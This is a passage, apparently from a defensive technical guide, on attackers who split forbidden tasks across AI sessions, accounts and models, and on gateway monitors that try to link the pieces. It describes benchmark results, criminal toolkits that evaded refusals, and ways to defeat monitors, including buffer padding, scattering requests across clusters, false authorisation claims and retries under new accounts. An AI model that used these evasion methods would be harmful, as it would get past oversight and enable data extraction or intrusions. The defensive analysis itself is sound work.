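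The control, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without safeguards, refused nothing but completed none of the tasks, so the agents' success required capability. For every agent, at least two-thirds of the failed split attacks failed because of mistakes in carrying out the work, not refusals. Better agents may therefore complete more split tasks. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than smaller models from the same families, apparently because they overthought the steps.

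Kothamasu and colleagues also gave each step on its own to three guard models, which judged between 96.5% and 97.3% of the steps harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 agreed with the guards at least 94% of the time, so the guards were mostly right about the individual steps. If each task had six steps, and each step had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, a gateway would flag at least one step in about 17% of attacks. The guards in the *PGuard* tests flagged between 5% and 15% of ordinary chat prompts. Those tests used different texts and partly different guards, but the comparison suggests that a step in a split task might be no more likely to be flagged than an ordinary prompt.

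### One conversation or several

DecompBench compares whole tasks with split ones, but it doesn't show whether the separate sessions made a difference, since a model might have accepted the same steps in one long conversation. In *Magnet*, which also proposes a detector, Isak and Dressman (2026) kept the steps the same and changed only how they delivered them. They tested nine models on two harmful goals, one involving phishing and the other an improvised weapon, with 20 runs for each combination.

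| Delivery | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All steps in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One step per turn, in one conversation | 26% |
| One step per session | 37.4% |

The increase from 26% to 37.4% is the most useful figure for a gateway's builder because it estimates how much an attacker gains when the model can't see the earlier steps. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the steps were in separate sessions, as expected if the missing context caused the increase.

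The averages hide large differences between models. Separate sessions made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The published scores for each part of the task imply that GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the threshold for success, however the steps were delivered, yet it completed many of the split tasks in DecompBench. A model's resistance on one kind of task is therefore poor evidence of its resistance on another, and a good result in one test doesn't show that an organisation's approved model is safe against splitting.

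The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between them. A run counted as a success if it earned at least half the points on a checklist, a threshold Isak and Dressman admit is arbitrary. A language model awarded the points, and in some runs it gave credit for not marking an email as a demonstration when the agent had written no email. This mistake could occur with any form of delivery, so it probably affects the differences less than the absolute rates.

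Isak and Dressman sent every step of an attack to models from one family, so they didn't test splitting across families. They expect that sending each step to whichever model resists it least would work better. That seems likely, given how much the models differed, but the 37.4% success rate doesn't measure how often a multi-model attack would succeed.

Two other tests are sometimes relevant but measure something else. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models succeeded about 8% to 88% of the time. Cisco combined splitting with four other tactics, including role-play and gradual escalation, so the figures don't isolate the effect of splitting. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) covers 600 harmful goals, far more than the other studies. But in its main experiment, model judges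 chose which of two systems gave more practical help, which doesn't establish whether either answer would have worked.

### Where the result ends up

The evidence available to a defender depends on what the split task produces. In DecompBench, the harm is a change to the company's own systems, such as a false entry in an audit log. Even if every prompt looked innocent, the company could still find the entry in the log. Isak and Dressman point out that extraction is harder to deal with, because only the attacker has the finished product. The salesperson's profile is an example of extraction. The company owns the customer database and the gateway, but the row that joins the four facts may be in a file on a personal laptop.

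An organisation can protect some systems without solving the general problem of detecting split tasks. For agents that can write to databases or send payments, it can put rules on the final action, such as requiring a second person to approve any change to audit records. Such a rule works regardless of how many requests the task is split into.

### Evidence from real attackers

The best recent evidence about criminals comes from an August 2026 report by Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. Coding tools store logs of their users' prompts, and Talos collected logs and other files left behind by attackers who used tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos reports that some of these attackers split risky work across sessions and files, and that this was effective.

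The most elaborate case was Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions without human supervision, mostly against targets in Southeast Asia. It divided each campaign among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused requests. The salesperson had to think of four requests and copy the answers by hand, but a toolkit like this can write the requests and pass on the answers for hundreds of steps.

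Many attackers used simpler methods. One of the most common was to claim ownership of the target, and other attackers described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty. The models often accepted such claims without proof, though they sometimes refused to continue without written authorisation. Splitting is one of several methods in the Talos report, but the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* gives it more prominence.

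A gateway can handle false claims of permission better than a provider can. A provider has no easy way to check whether a stranger owns a server, but a company knows who its security testers are and which systems they may test, so its gateway can check the claim against the staff directory before sending the request.

In another case, a model refused to look for weaknesses in an application on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an unrestricted model, which did the work quickly. The attacker used two models but didn't split the task, because the second model received the openly forbidden request. An approved-model list would stop the switch if the attacker could reach models only through the gateway. If the unrestricted model ran elsewhere, the gateway's log would contain a series of refusals and then no further requests.

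Reports from AI companies also mix these behaviours. Isak and Dressman cite threat reports by Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026, which describe attackers who used several accounts, sessions or types of model to refine harmful work. People also change models for ordinary reasons, such as price or how well a model does a particular task, so using several models doesn't prove that someone is trying to avoid detection.

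The evidence for splitting itself is clearer. Brown and colleagues describe Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign in which the attackers broke intrusions into many requests that each seemed plausible. They also cite a case from OpenAI's February 2025 report of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. Honest applicants also draft cover letters and prepare interview answers, and only the false identity made these tasks part of a fraud.

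None of these sources shows what share of misuse involves splitting. Talos gives no count, and its collection comes from careless attackers who left their files where researchers could find them. The companies' reports cover cases they detected. Both probably miss the most careful people, whose requests would look like everyone else's. The laboratory results have the opposite bias, because researchers chose tasks they could split and often had an expert or a capable model do the splitting. Together, the sources show that the method works and that criminals use it, but an organisation can't use an attack success rate of 40% or 60% to estimate how many split tasks pass through its own gateway.

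## Linking requests to detect a split task

An organisation needs a stateful monitor that compares requests across sessions and models to notice that the salesperson's four requests add up to a customer profile. Its builders must decide how to identify requests from the same person, what to keep from each request and for how long, how often to assess the stored information, and how to respond when the monitor flags a possible split task.

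### The linking key

For staff, the best linking key is the company's single sign-on login. It stays the same when the salesperson closes a session or changes models, so the gateway can link all four requests to the same login, even if they went to different providers.

Linking requests by session ID is too narrow, because every new session starts a new record, while linking them by a shared credential mixes different people's requests. If a department's writing tool calls the gateway under a single credential, the monitor will combine one person's order totals with another person's postcodes and detect a profile that nobody is building. Sun and colleagues point out that splitting one person's history lets an attack pass, and merging several people's histories makes honest work look harmful. Applications should therefore pass on a stable code for each user, and an agent's calls should carry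 the login of the person it works for.

Per-user monitoring assumes that people keep the same account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rotate accounts, though opening new ones takes effort and may look suspicious. Rotation is harder inside a company, which normally issues one login to each employee, so a second login is usually stolen or borrowed from a colleague. Isak and Dressman suggest device fingerprints and IP addresses as additional keys. These would connect two logins on one laptop, but they would also connect everyone who shares a computer, as warehouse workers might.

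A linking key is useful only if the gateway also keeps enough content to compare, which a usage record like PayPal's doesn't.

### What to keep

An organisation can keep the full text, a shortened history or only some extracted facts. The four main designs make different choices:

| Design | What it keeps | How it links requests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the accumulated conversation | All the text | Conversation or login | High cost; evidence gets lost among routine messages |
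| Keep the most suspicious messages | A few dozen messages per person | Login | Drops pieces that look ordinary |
| Cluster similar requests | Numerical representations, sometimes with excerpts | Similarity of content | Related honest work looks alike |
| Keep a ledger | A row of marks per person | Login | Experts have to foresee the task |

### Judging the accumulated conversation

In the simplest design, a model reads everything so far and judges whether it amounts to something forbidden. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed such a *sequential monitor* in 2025, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested the idea again. It used 582 harmful tasks from Chen's dataset, each split into three to 13 requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. A language model, Gemma 4, played both the agent that carried out the requests and its tools.

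One of their measures is AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The recall figures below are for monitors that wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless conversations.

| Monitor | AUC, split tasks | Recall, split tasks | AUC, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's latest message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 |
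| Reads everything, judges what the tasks add up to | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 |

Reading the history raised recall by about 17 percentage points. Two of Chen's own prompts did about as well as the sequential monitor in the table, with AUCs of 0.945 and 0.958. But a 10% false-positive rate would be far too high for most gateways. The recall figures also count a flag raised at any point in the conversation, even before the agent had done anything harmful.

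The last column covers hijacked agents, where an attacker had planted instructions in a tool's result. The monitor that judged the tasks did little better than guessing on these. Asking about the agent's action instead fixed this problem and worked almost as well on split tasks, so it is the better question for a gateway to use.

These tests took place within single conversations. Each new session starts a new history, so if a person opens one for each piece of a task, the gateway has to join the sessions before the monitor reads them. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested this with 26 attacks, each spread across dozens of sessions, and 28 harmless histories, half of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. In a second version, a stronger model rewrote the sessions that had given the attacks away, to try to get each one past a judge that read only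 that session.

| What the judge read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, rewritten | False alarms, ordinary histories | False alarms, histories resembling attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 most suspicious messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

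The judge did no better on the rewritten attacks with the full log than with separate sessions. It missed six attacks in the full log that it caught when it read the sessions one by one. A few revealing messages had little effect among so many routine ones. Length alone doesn't explain the misses, because the logs fitted easily into the model's context window. Many of the rewritten sessions also presented the work as an approved exercise, and the judge treated it as one. Azarafrooz's judge had no staff directory to check these claims against.

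Joining sessions also creates a way to attack the monitor, because fragments that mean nothing separately can form an instruction to the judge once they are in the same log.

This design also requires a lot of computation. If the monitor rereads everything after each message, a person's first 100 messages require 5,050 message readings. Caching reduces the computation, but the organisation still has to store every word its staff exchange with the models.

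### Keeping the most suspicious messages

Azarafrooz got the best results by keeping only the 50 most suspicious messages. The test was small and used one family of models, and its author works for a company, Intrinsec AI. Four histories account for the gap in false alarms between this method and the full log. The idea also has support from the BSD paper, the source of the biology questions described earlier, which tested two similar per-user defences.

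Brown and colleagues first tested a guard model, Llama Guard 3, that checked each prompt alone. Its AUC on the pieces of split tasks was 0.60, not much better than guessing. Its AUC rose to 0.76 after training on a fifth of the test prompts.

Later versions of the defence stored each user's past prompts. The first kept a *rolling window* of the most recent prompts. It worked when half the prompts were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out. The second kept a *buffer* of the 30 prompts with the highest suspicion scores from the user's whole history. A classifier then classified the user as harmful or not from the buffer, and if so, the system denied that user's later requests.

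Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier prompts. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 with the buffer. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit of the extra history depends on the choice of judge.

The buffer withstood padding well. At 90% recall, between 13% and 19% of its flags were correct, whether one prompt in 10 was harmful or only one in 4,000. Over the same range, the precision of the single-prompt check fell from 16% to almost nothing. Even so, more than four in five of the buffer's flags were wrong. (The paper labels this share of wrong flags "FPR", which makes it easy to misread as the share of honest users flagged.)

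A buffer keeps a piece of a split task only if that piece looks more suspicious than the person's other prompts. Any 30 prompts about angry customers, lost passwords or medication would displace the salesperson's request to add up order totals.

An attacker can also fill the buffer on purpose. Isak and Dressman built a 20-message version and added copies of one attack session. Recall fell from 59% to 43% with 25 copies but was 71% with 15, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Deleting exact duplicates is an easy remedy, but it won't remove reworded copies.

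### Clustering similar requests across accounts

If the gateway has no reliable login to work with, it can link requests by their content. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for cyberattacks that an attacker spreads across many accounts. It processes each request as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request and its conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
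2. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious conversations, without duplicates, in order of their scores.
5. If the new request is fairly suspicious, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

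Step 5 runs rarely, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay. With 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, and the ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate.

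The larger test had up to 27,200 harmless conversations, so 1.47% means up to about 400 were wrongly interrupted. The monitor's lead had already narrowed when one in 100 conversations was harmful, and harmful conversations are much rarer than that at most companies.

Six testers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months and found two main faults. Attackers could scatter an attack across neighbouring clusters by changing file names and vocabulary, and ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues then compared each request with several related clusters and kept only the strongest evidence. Clustering also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse their wording across sessions and accounts.

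The salesperson would probably escape this monitor. Order totals, postcodes, delivery slots and email domains are different subjects, so the four requests would fall into four clusters, each full of other people's ordinary work. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by training a model to place the pieces of one harmful task close together even when their subjects differ. TwinGate blocks a request that falls close enough to an earlier one. To limit false alarms, it first checks whether the request has nearly the same plain meaning as an earlier one, and if so reuses the earlier verdict.

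TwinGate needs no user identity and stores vectors and verdicts instead of text. It caught at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. At a million requests a day, that rate could mean almost 2,000 wrong blocks daily. TwinGate was trained on published collections of harmful requests, so a company would have to retrain it before it could recognise a forbidden customer profile.

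Any method that links accounts by content can mistake teamwork for an attack. The 2026 paper *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* describes a detector for people who use many accounts to copy a model by querying it extensively. It reports that the detector flagged legitimate joint evaluations 97% of the time when they used ten accounts and 42% of the time when they used three. A company where ten analysts run the same quarterly report should expect similar false alarms.

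Clustering is therefore most useful for traffic without reliable user codes and for staff who may be working together. When one employee uses one login, the gateway can link their requests by that login, which works better than linking them by similarity.

### Keeping a ledger of what each person has obtained

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, records which parts of a forbidden task each person already has.

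1. Experts list the components of each forbidden task. For the customer profile these are spending, home area, daily routine and employer.
2. A model reads the answers from each session and writes a row of marks, with a 1 for each component the answers supplied and a 0 for each of the others.
3. Magnet merges the new row with the person's existing row by a *bitwise OR*, which puts a 1 in any position where either row has one.
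4. Magnet flags the person when the share of components they have reaches a threshold.

Suppose the salesperson works through the profile in separate sessions and asks for updated order totals along the way:

| Session | What the answer supplied | Marks | Ledger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spending | 1000 | 1000 |
| 2 | Home area | 0100 | 1100 |
| 3 | Spending again | 1000 | 1100 |
| 4 | Daily routine | 0010 | 1110 |

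The ledger now shows three of the four components. Isak and Dressman let the operator choose the threshold. If it were 75%, Magnet would flag the salesperson at this point, before they ask about the employer. Repeating a request adds nothing to the ledger, and harmless work doesn't remove a mark. The answers can also come from different providers, as long as the gateway can read them all.

Magnet checks answers rather than prompts because people can easily disguise their reasons for asking. The salesperson might say the postcodes are for a delivery review, but the answer still reveals the customer's home area. Azarafrooz's rewritten attacks support this choice, since false explanations in the prompts misled the judge.

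#### The test

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. They summarise each result with F1, calculated from precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The detector that read each session separately had a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 44.6%. Their average is about 70%, but the low recall pulls F1 down to 61%.

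| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history (20 most suspicious messages) | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Linking sessions made a large difference, whichever of the two methods was used. The published percentages fit a test with 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, in which Magnet caught 126 attacks and the compressed history caught 121. A difference of five attacks is too small to show which design is better.

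The high precision also depends on half the scenarios being attacks. The same figures imply six false alarms among the 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. At these rates, in a company with 10,000 employees, ten of whom were splitting forbidden tasks, Magnet would catch seven or eight of them and flag about 360 honest people. The number of false alarms could be higher, because the harmless scenarios came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, not from colleagues doing closely related work.

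The paper's introduction says that adding harmless sessions weakens the compressed detector, but its results section describes all the detectors as fairly stable under this change. The compressed detector performs worse only in the test with copied sessions, so Magnet's resistance to ordinary padding is no clear reason to prefer it.

#### Tasks that nobody foresaw

Magnet can't detect a task that is missing from its list, so Isak and Dressman compare it to antivirus signatures. Their test covered only two tasks, which the experts had already broken into parts. An attacker may also divide a listed task into components that the experts didn't consider.

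This is less of a problem for a company than for a provider, which has to consider everything its customers might do. A company can begin with the few uses its own policy forbids and ask the people who know the work what each one requires. The furniture retailer's marketing staff could write the list for a customer profile in an afternoon. For unforeseen tasks, the company can run a second monitor that reads the most suspicious messages and needs no list.

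#### Honest work that fits the pattern

A delivery planner groups postcodes and compares time slots every day, so the planner's ledger would be 0110. Adding up some orders even once would set the first bit and change the ledger to 1110, the same as the salesperson's.

The ledger in this example also doesn't record which customer each answer was about. Someone who learned a different fact about each of four customers would have all four marks without having profiled any of them. Adding a customer reference to each mark would solve this, but the salesperson's requests don't name the customer, and the references would make the ledger more sensitive.

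Information from outside the requests, such as a user's role, helps more. The gateway has a record that the planner works in logistics, so it can ignore the two marks that come with the job and act only if the others appear. The salesperson has no such reason to study delivery times. Exceptions by role need regular review, because an insider who plans deliveries would benefit from them too.

### How long to keep the evidence

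A monitor can't connect requests if it deletes the first before the last arrives, so it should keep records for a long time. The drawback is that honest people also collect marks over time, and Magnet's ledger never removes them.

Suppose an honest employee has a 10% chance of earning each of the four marks in any month, independently of the others. Over a year, the chance of reaching three marks is about 4% if the ledger is cleared every month and about 68% if it keeps every mark. Real work is less random, but a permanent ledger will eventually flag many long-serving employees. Each mark should therefore be dated and expire, perhaps after one to three months. Someone who waits for their marks to expire will escape detection, and the organisation has to accept that or review far more honest staff.

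Keeping prompts for a long time also creates a privacy problem. Employees ask models about their health, their managers and their pay, and a searchable store of those questions would attract people who should not read it. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance. The law may also limit what an employer can do. The European Union's data protection regulation requires organisations to delete or anonymise personal data once they no longer need it for its purpose, and German works councils have a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees. A company should take legal advice in each country before switching on such a monitor.

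Storing marks instead of text reduces the exposure. Someone who stole the ledger would learn that a user had obtained three components of a customer profile, but wouldn't get the user's conversations. The marks are still personal data, and without context they can make a user look guilty. They are also hard to check, because a reviewer who sees only 1110 can't tell the planner from the salesperson.

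A sensible compromise is to keep encrypted text for a few weeks and dated marks for somewhat longer. Opening the text should require both a flag and a second person's approval. Staff should know that the monitor exists and what it looks for. This will help some evaders, but it will deter people who would otherwise break the rule casually.

### How often to judge

A monitor can check for a split task before the gateway forwards each request, at the end of each session, or overnight. Only the first option can stop the current request. A nightly check costs less to run and doesn't delay requests, but the salesperson could finish the profile before it runs.

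Waiting for more evidence has a price too. TwinGate's developers varied the number of similar earlier requests it needed before it would block one, while holding the false-positive rate below 0.2%:

| Earlier matches required | Recall | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

When TwinGate required three matches, it missed about half the harmful tasks. By the time it caught the others, the attacker already had about three answers.

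The two-stage checking used for single requests also works here. A cheap model could mark each answer as it arrives and call a stronger one when someone gains a component. With a ledger, the decision can change only when a new mark appears, so the salesperson's repeated order totals in session 3 need no further judgment. Marking at the end of the session is simpler, but then the monitor can't stop someone who asks for everything in one session.

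### What happens on a flag

The BSD defence blocks a flagged user's later requests. That may suit a public service, but most of the defence's flags were wrong, so a company that copied it would regularly cut honest employees off from a tool they need for work. A person should normally review a stateful monitor's flag before the gateway acts on it.

The reviewer needs to know which components the employee obtained, when, from which models, and what the employee's job is. A ledger provides most of this in a form that is easy to explain. An employee can respond to a specific finding, such as "three of the four parts of a customer profile, in two days", more easily than to a suspicion score of 0.83. If the job explains the pattern, the reviewer closes the case and records the exception. Otherwise, the reviewer can ask for approval to read the sessions that produced the ledger entries, and then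 talk to the employee.

While the review is under way, the gateway could hold back only requests that would supply the missing component, so that the salesperson can't look up the employer but can still write emails. When an agent tries to send a payment or delete data, it makes sense to pause the action immediately, because a reviewer can't undo it later.

Reviewers should also see whether the model refused. Pramod and colleagues edited harmful conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the edited conversations on most of the models tested. A refused attempt may justify talking to the employee, but reviewers shouldn't treat it as a completed violation, because the model supplied nothing.

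## When requests cannot be linked to one person

Every monitor in the previous section needs something that links requests, such as a shared login or similar content. Someone who sends each piece of a task from a different account and combines the answers on their own computer may leave no such link. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues proved a limit on how well any monitor can perform in this situation if it has only the requests and the service's own information about who sent them.

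### One log, two worlds

The proof compares two scenarios that produce the same record. Suppose four employees at the furniture retailer each send one of the four requests that make up a customer profile.

- In the first world, they are working together. They paste their answers into a shared spreadsheet, which completes the forbidden profile.
- In the second world, they have never discussed it. One is adding up orders for the accounts, another is planning deliveries, and each keeps their own answer.

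The gateway receives the same text from the same logins at the same times in both worlds. A monitor bases its decisions on that information, so it makes the same decisions in both. (If it uses random numbers, the proof assumes they are the same in both worlds.) Allowing all four requests violates the policy only in the first world. Blocking one prevents a profile in the first world but interrupts honest work in the second.

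A better model can't solve this. Even if it could identify exactly what each answer supplies, it would do so from the same text and get the same result in both worlds. The proof also covers risk scores, summaries and the protected model's draft answers, because the service computes them all from the requests. A monitor may use timing, routing and any other clue in the record, and in practice these sometimes link requests to one person. When they don't, only outside evidence, such as the spreadsheet, can distinguish the two worlds.

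### What blocking costs

A monitor can still block requests that might belong to a forbidden task, if the organisation accepts that it will block some honest people too. Sun and colleagues calculated how many honest requests would be blocked by an ideal monitor that always recognises what a request supplies. For each piece of a task, they group the attacker's request with the *matching benign requests*, in which honest users ask for the same thing. They assume that any request in the group is equally likely to be the attacker's.

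To stop a task, the monitor has to block only one piece, so it should choose the piece with the fewest matching benign requests. It can't tell which request is the attacker's, so to be certain it has to block them all. Let *D* be the number of benign requests it would block by doing this for every task, and *B* the number it can expect to block within the organisation's limit. If the attacker has one attempt at each piece, the best possible monitor achieves:

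lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B / D)

This is the success rate on the task that the monitor protects least well. In the paper's balanced case, there are 91 tasks with 365 pieces between them, and each piece has one matching benign request. Stopping every task means blocking 91 of the 365 benign requests, or about 25%. If the organisation will block only 1%, *B* is 3.65, and the attacker succeeds about 96% of the time:

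1 − 3.65 / 91 ≈ 0.96

The monitor's best strategy within that limit is to block one piece of every task in a random 4% of cases and block nothing in the rest.

Attackers can also try again after a block. If everyone, honest or not, makes up to *R* attempts, the limit becomes:

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β)))

Here β is the share of matching benign requests that the monitor blocks, including retries, and *d* is 91/365, or about 0.2493. With 1% blocked and five attempts, the sum is:

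1 − 0.01 / (0.2493 × (5 − 4 × 0.01)) ≈ 0.992

The rise from 96% to 99% depends on how the organisation counts harm to honest users. An honest user who never gets through makes five blocked requests instead of one, which uses up the 1% allowance faster. If the organisation lets the monitor shut out 1% of honest users completely, the attacker's success rate stays at 96% for any number of attempts. That seems fairer, since an employee who gets an answer on the second try has lost little. But the monitor would have to block every retry of the pieces it had chosen, and the monitors in the experiment didn't do that.

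### The experiment

Sun and colleagues built their test from synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks, each with an unauthorised goal. Two commercial models refused every task. A local model with its refusals removed couldn't complete the tasks alone, but it could split them into requests that the protected service answered. Automated tests checked each answer and the finished program. The final set had 91 tasks, and language models wrote 11,393 benign requests to match the pieces of those tasks.

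A policy could block at most 1% of the matching benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated everyday requests. The table gives results for ten policies on 21 tasks the researchers kept for evaluation, with one attempt per piece. The last row is a reference point, because it requires information no service has.

| Policy | Attack success | Matching benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% |
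| Four monitors, including versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Model that judges a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Word-pattern classifier, single requests | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Model that compares requests with known forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Ledger of pieces, imperfect recognition | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| One ledger for all users, perfect recognition | 0% | 22.3% |
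| Reference: knows who pools answers | 0% | 0% |

None of the ten policies both stopped the attacks and stayed within the limits. When the ledger with perfect recognition covered all users together, it stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matching benign requests. Keeping a separate ledger for each account blocked no honest users, but it also stopped no attacks, because each piece of an attack came from a new account.

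The other monitors had handicaps that make their results less informative. Several used a small judge model that received at most 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matching benign requests opened with more background text than that, so the judge never received the actual question. The version of TwinGate tested received only the first 64 tokens of texts that were usually more than a thousand tokens long. Sun and colleagues found these faults themselves, and when they removed the background text, the monitors still couldn't distinguish the attacker's requests from the matching ones. Even so, the table is a poor guide to how well TwinGate or a clustering monitor would work in its intended setting.

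Retries undid the few good results. In an easier version of the test, the word-pattern classifier held attack success to about 9% and the imperfect ledger held it to zero. With one retry per piece, both figures rose to about 99%.

In another simulation, the attacker's program could vary its wording, its accounts and the timing of its requests. Its only feedback was whether the service allowed or blocked each request. Its median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker with a fixed approach. The monitor can't adapt in the same way, because blocking a request doesn't reveal whether the sender was an attacker or an honest user.

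### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem holds for any subject, but the percentages come from 91 programming tasks, and the protected service was a DeepSeek model as it behaved on one day in July 2026. The researchers also kept only tasks that an attacker could complete. Of the 491 they screened, 262 worked from start to finish with no monitor in place, so a 99% success rate excludes tasks that fail even without a monitor.

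Real tasks may also share pieces, and blocking a shared piece can stop several tasks at once. Blocking every task meant also blocking 17.5% of the 11,393 benign requests when tasks shared no pieces, and 13.4% when 80% of pieces were shared.

The percentages are also shares of the matching requests, which may be rare. In one of the paper's simulations they made up 0.061% of benign traffic, so a perfect ledger that blocked a quarter of them would interrupt about 155 in every million benign requests. Sun and colleagues warn that counting blocks as a share of all traffic can make a disruptive monitor look harmless, and the blocks would all fall on people who do one kind of work. But a company might accept 155 interruptions if a supervisor could lift each block quickly. The greater obstacle is that no real monitor recognises the pieces perfectly.

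The most important assumption is that honest requests come from accounts as new and unfamiliar as the attacker's. Nobody outside the providers knows how often that is true, and public data doesn't show who pools answers. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned honest users to groups in hundreds of ways. With 1% of matching requests blocked and one attempt per piece, the attacker's median success rate was 80%, and most results fell between 36% and 91%.

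Finally, the theorem assumes that attackers can open accounts freely. The attacks in the experiment needed only about 3.5 accounts per task when nothing was blocked, and the researchers didn't estimate what those accounts would cost.

### When defence remains possible

If honest users return often enough to be recognised, a monitor can let familiar groups through and block newcomers who ask for a sensitive piece. In the most favourable case Sun and colleagues tested, this stopped every single-attempt attack and blocked only 0.8% of matching benign requests, compared with 17.5% when all honest users were newcomers too. Retries also weaken this defence. With 1% of requests blocked, attack success was 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen, so the service also needs to limit how often someone can retry under a new identity.

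*Reliable identity* links requests to the person who made them. If every person has one verified account, a ledger for each account is enough to catch someone who works alone. However, people then have to prove who they are, which excludes some honest users and creates sensitive records. Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce this problem by letting users prove that they hold only one account without revealing their names.

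*Charging for new accounts* makes repeated attempts expensive. If each account required a $20 payment, an attack that used 3.5 accounts per task would cost about $70 for each task, and more with retries. That would deter someone who wanted thousands of small results but not someone planning a large theft. Payment details can also show that several accounts have the same owner.

*Scoped permission* limits who can obtain a piece. If only the retailer's logistics staff can use a model to analyse delivery times, a salesperson needs a colleague's help to complete a profile.

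*Control over how answers are used* doesn't require the service to identify the attacker. For example, a second person might have to approve an agent's final action, or the agent might work in a closed environment where it can use an answer but can't export it. Neither control helps with extraction, because the user has already read the answers.

### What staff logins change

Sun and colleagues studied a public service, but extending their result to a workplace seems reasonable because a company's gateway has most of what the favourable case requires. Each employee has one login and a known job, and the same accountants add up orders every month, so a request from an unfamiliar person is informative. A blocked employee also can't immediately return under a new identity.

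An insider who works alone through the gateway is therefore close to the favourable case. Isak and Dressman tested their ledger, Magnet, in these conditions because they assumed that an attacker doesn't spread activity across accounts. Its 75% recall shouldn't be expected when an attacker uses several accounts.

Individual ledgers can miss colleagues who pool their answers. If one salesperson obtains a customer's spending and home area and another obtains the customer's daily routine and employer, their ledgers show 1100 and 0011, and neither reaches the 75% threshold. A joint ledger for the department would show 1111, but so would one for any department whose members do all four kinds of work. A shared folder or the customer database's access records may provide better evidence.

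The gateway also can't link calls that bypass it, because it has no record of them. If the company runs a public chatbot, its users may be able to open new accounts as easily as the attacker in the theorem.

### How providers link accounts

Public providers have evidence that attackers open accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

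Anthropic still traced each campaign to a particular company, using IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had observed the same actors. It has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts and tightened verification for the educational, security-research and start-up programmes most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

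Sun and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because the accounts could be linked. The campaigns were also large, with more than 150,000 exchanges in even the smallest. A split task may need only three or four, which leaves far less to correlate.

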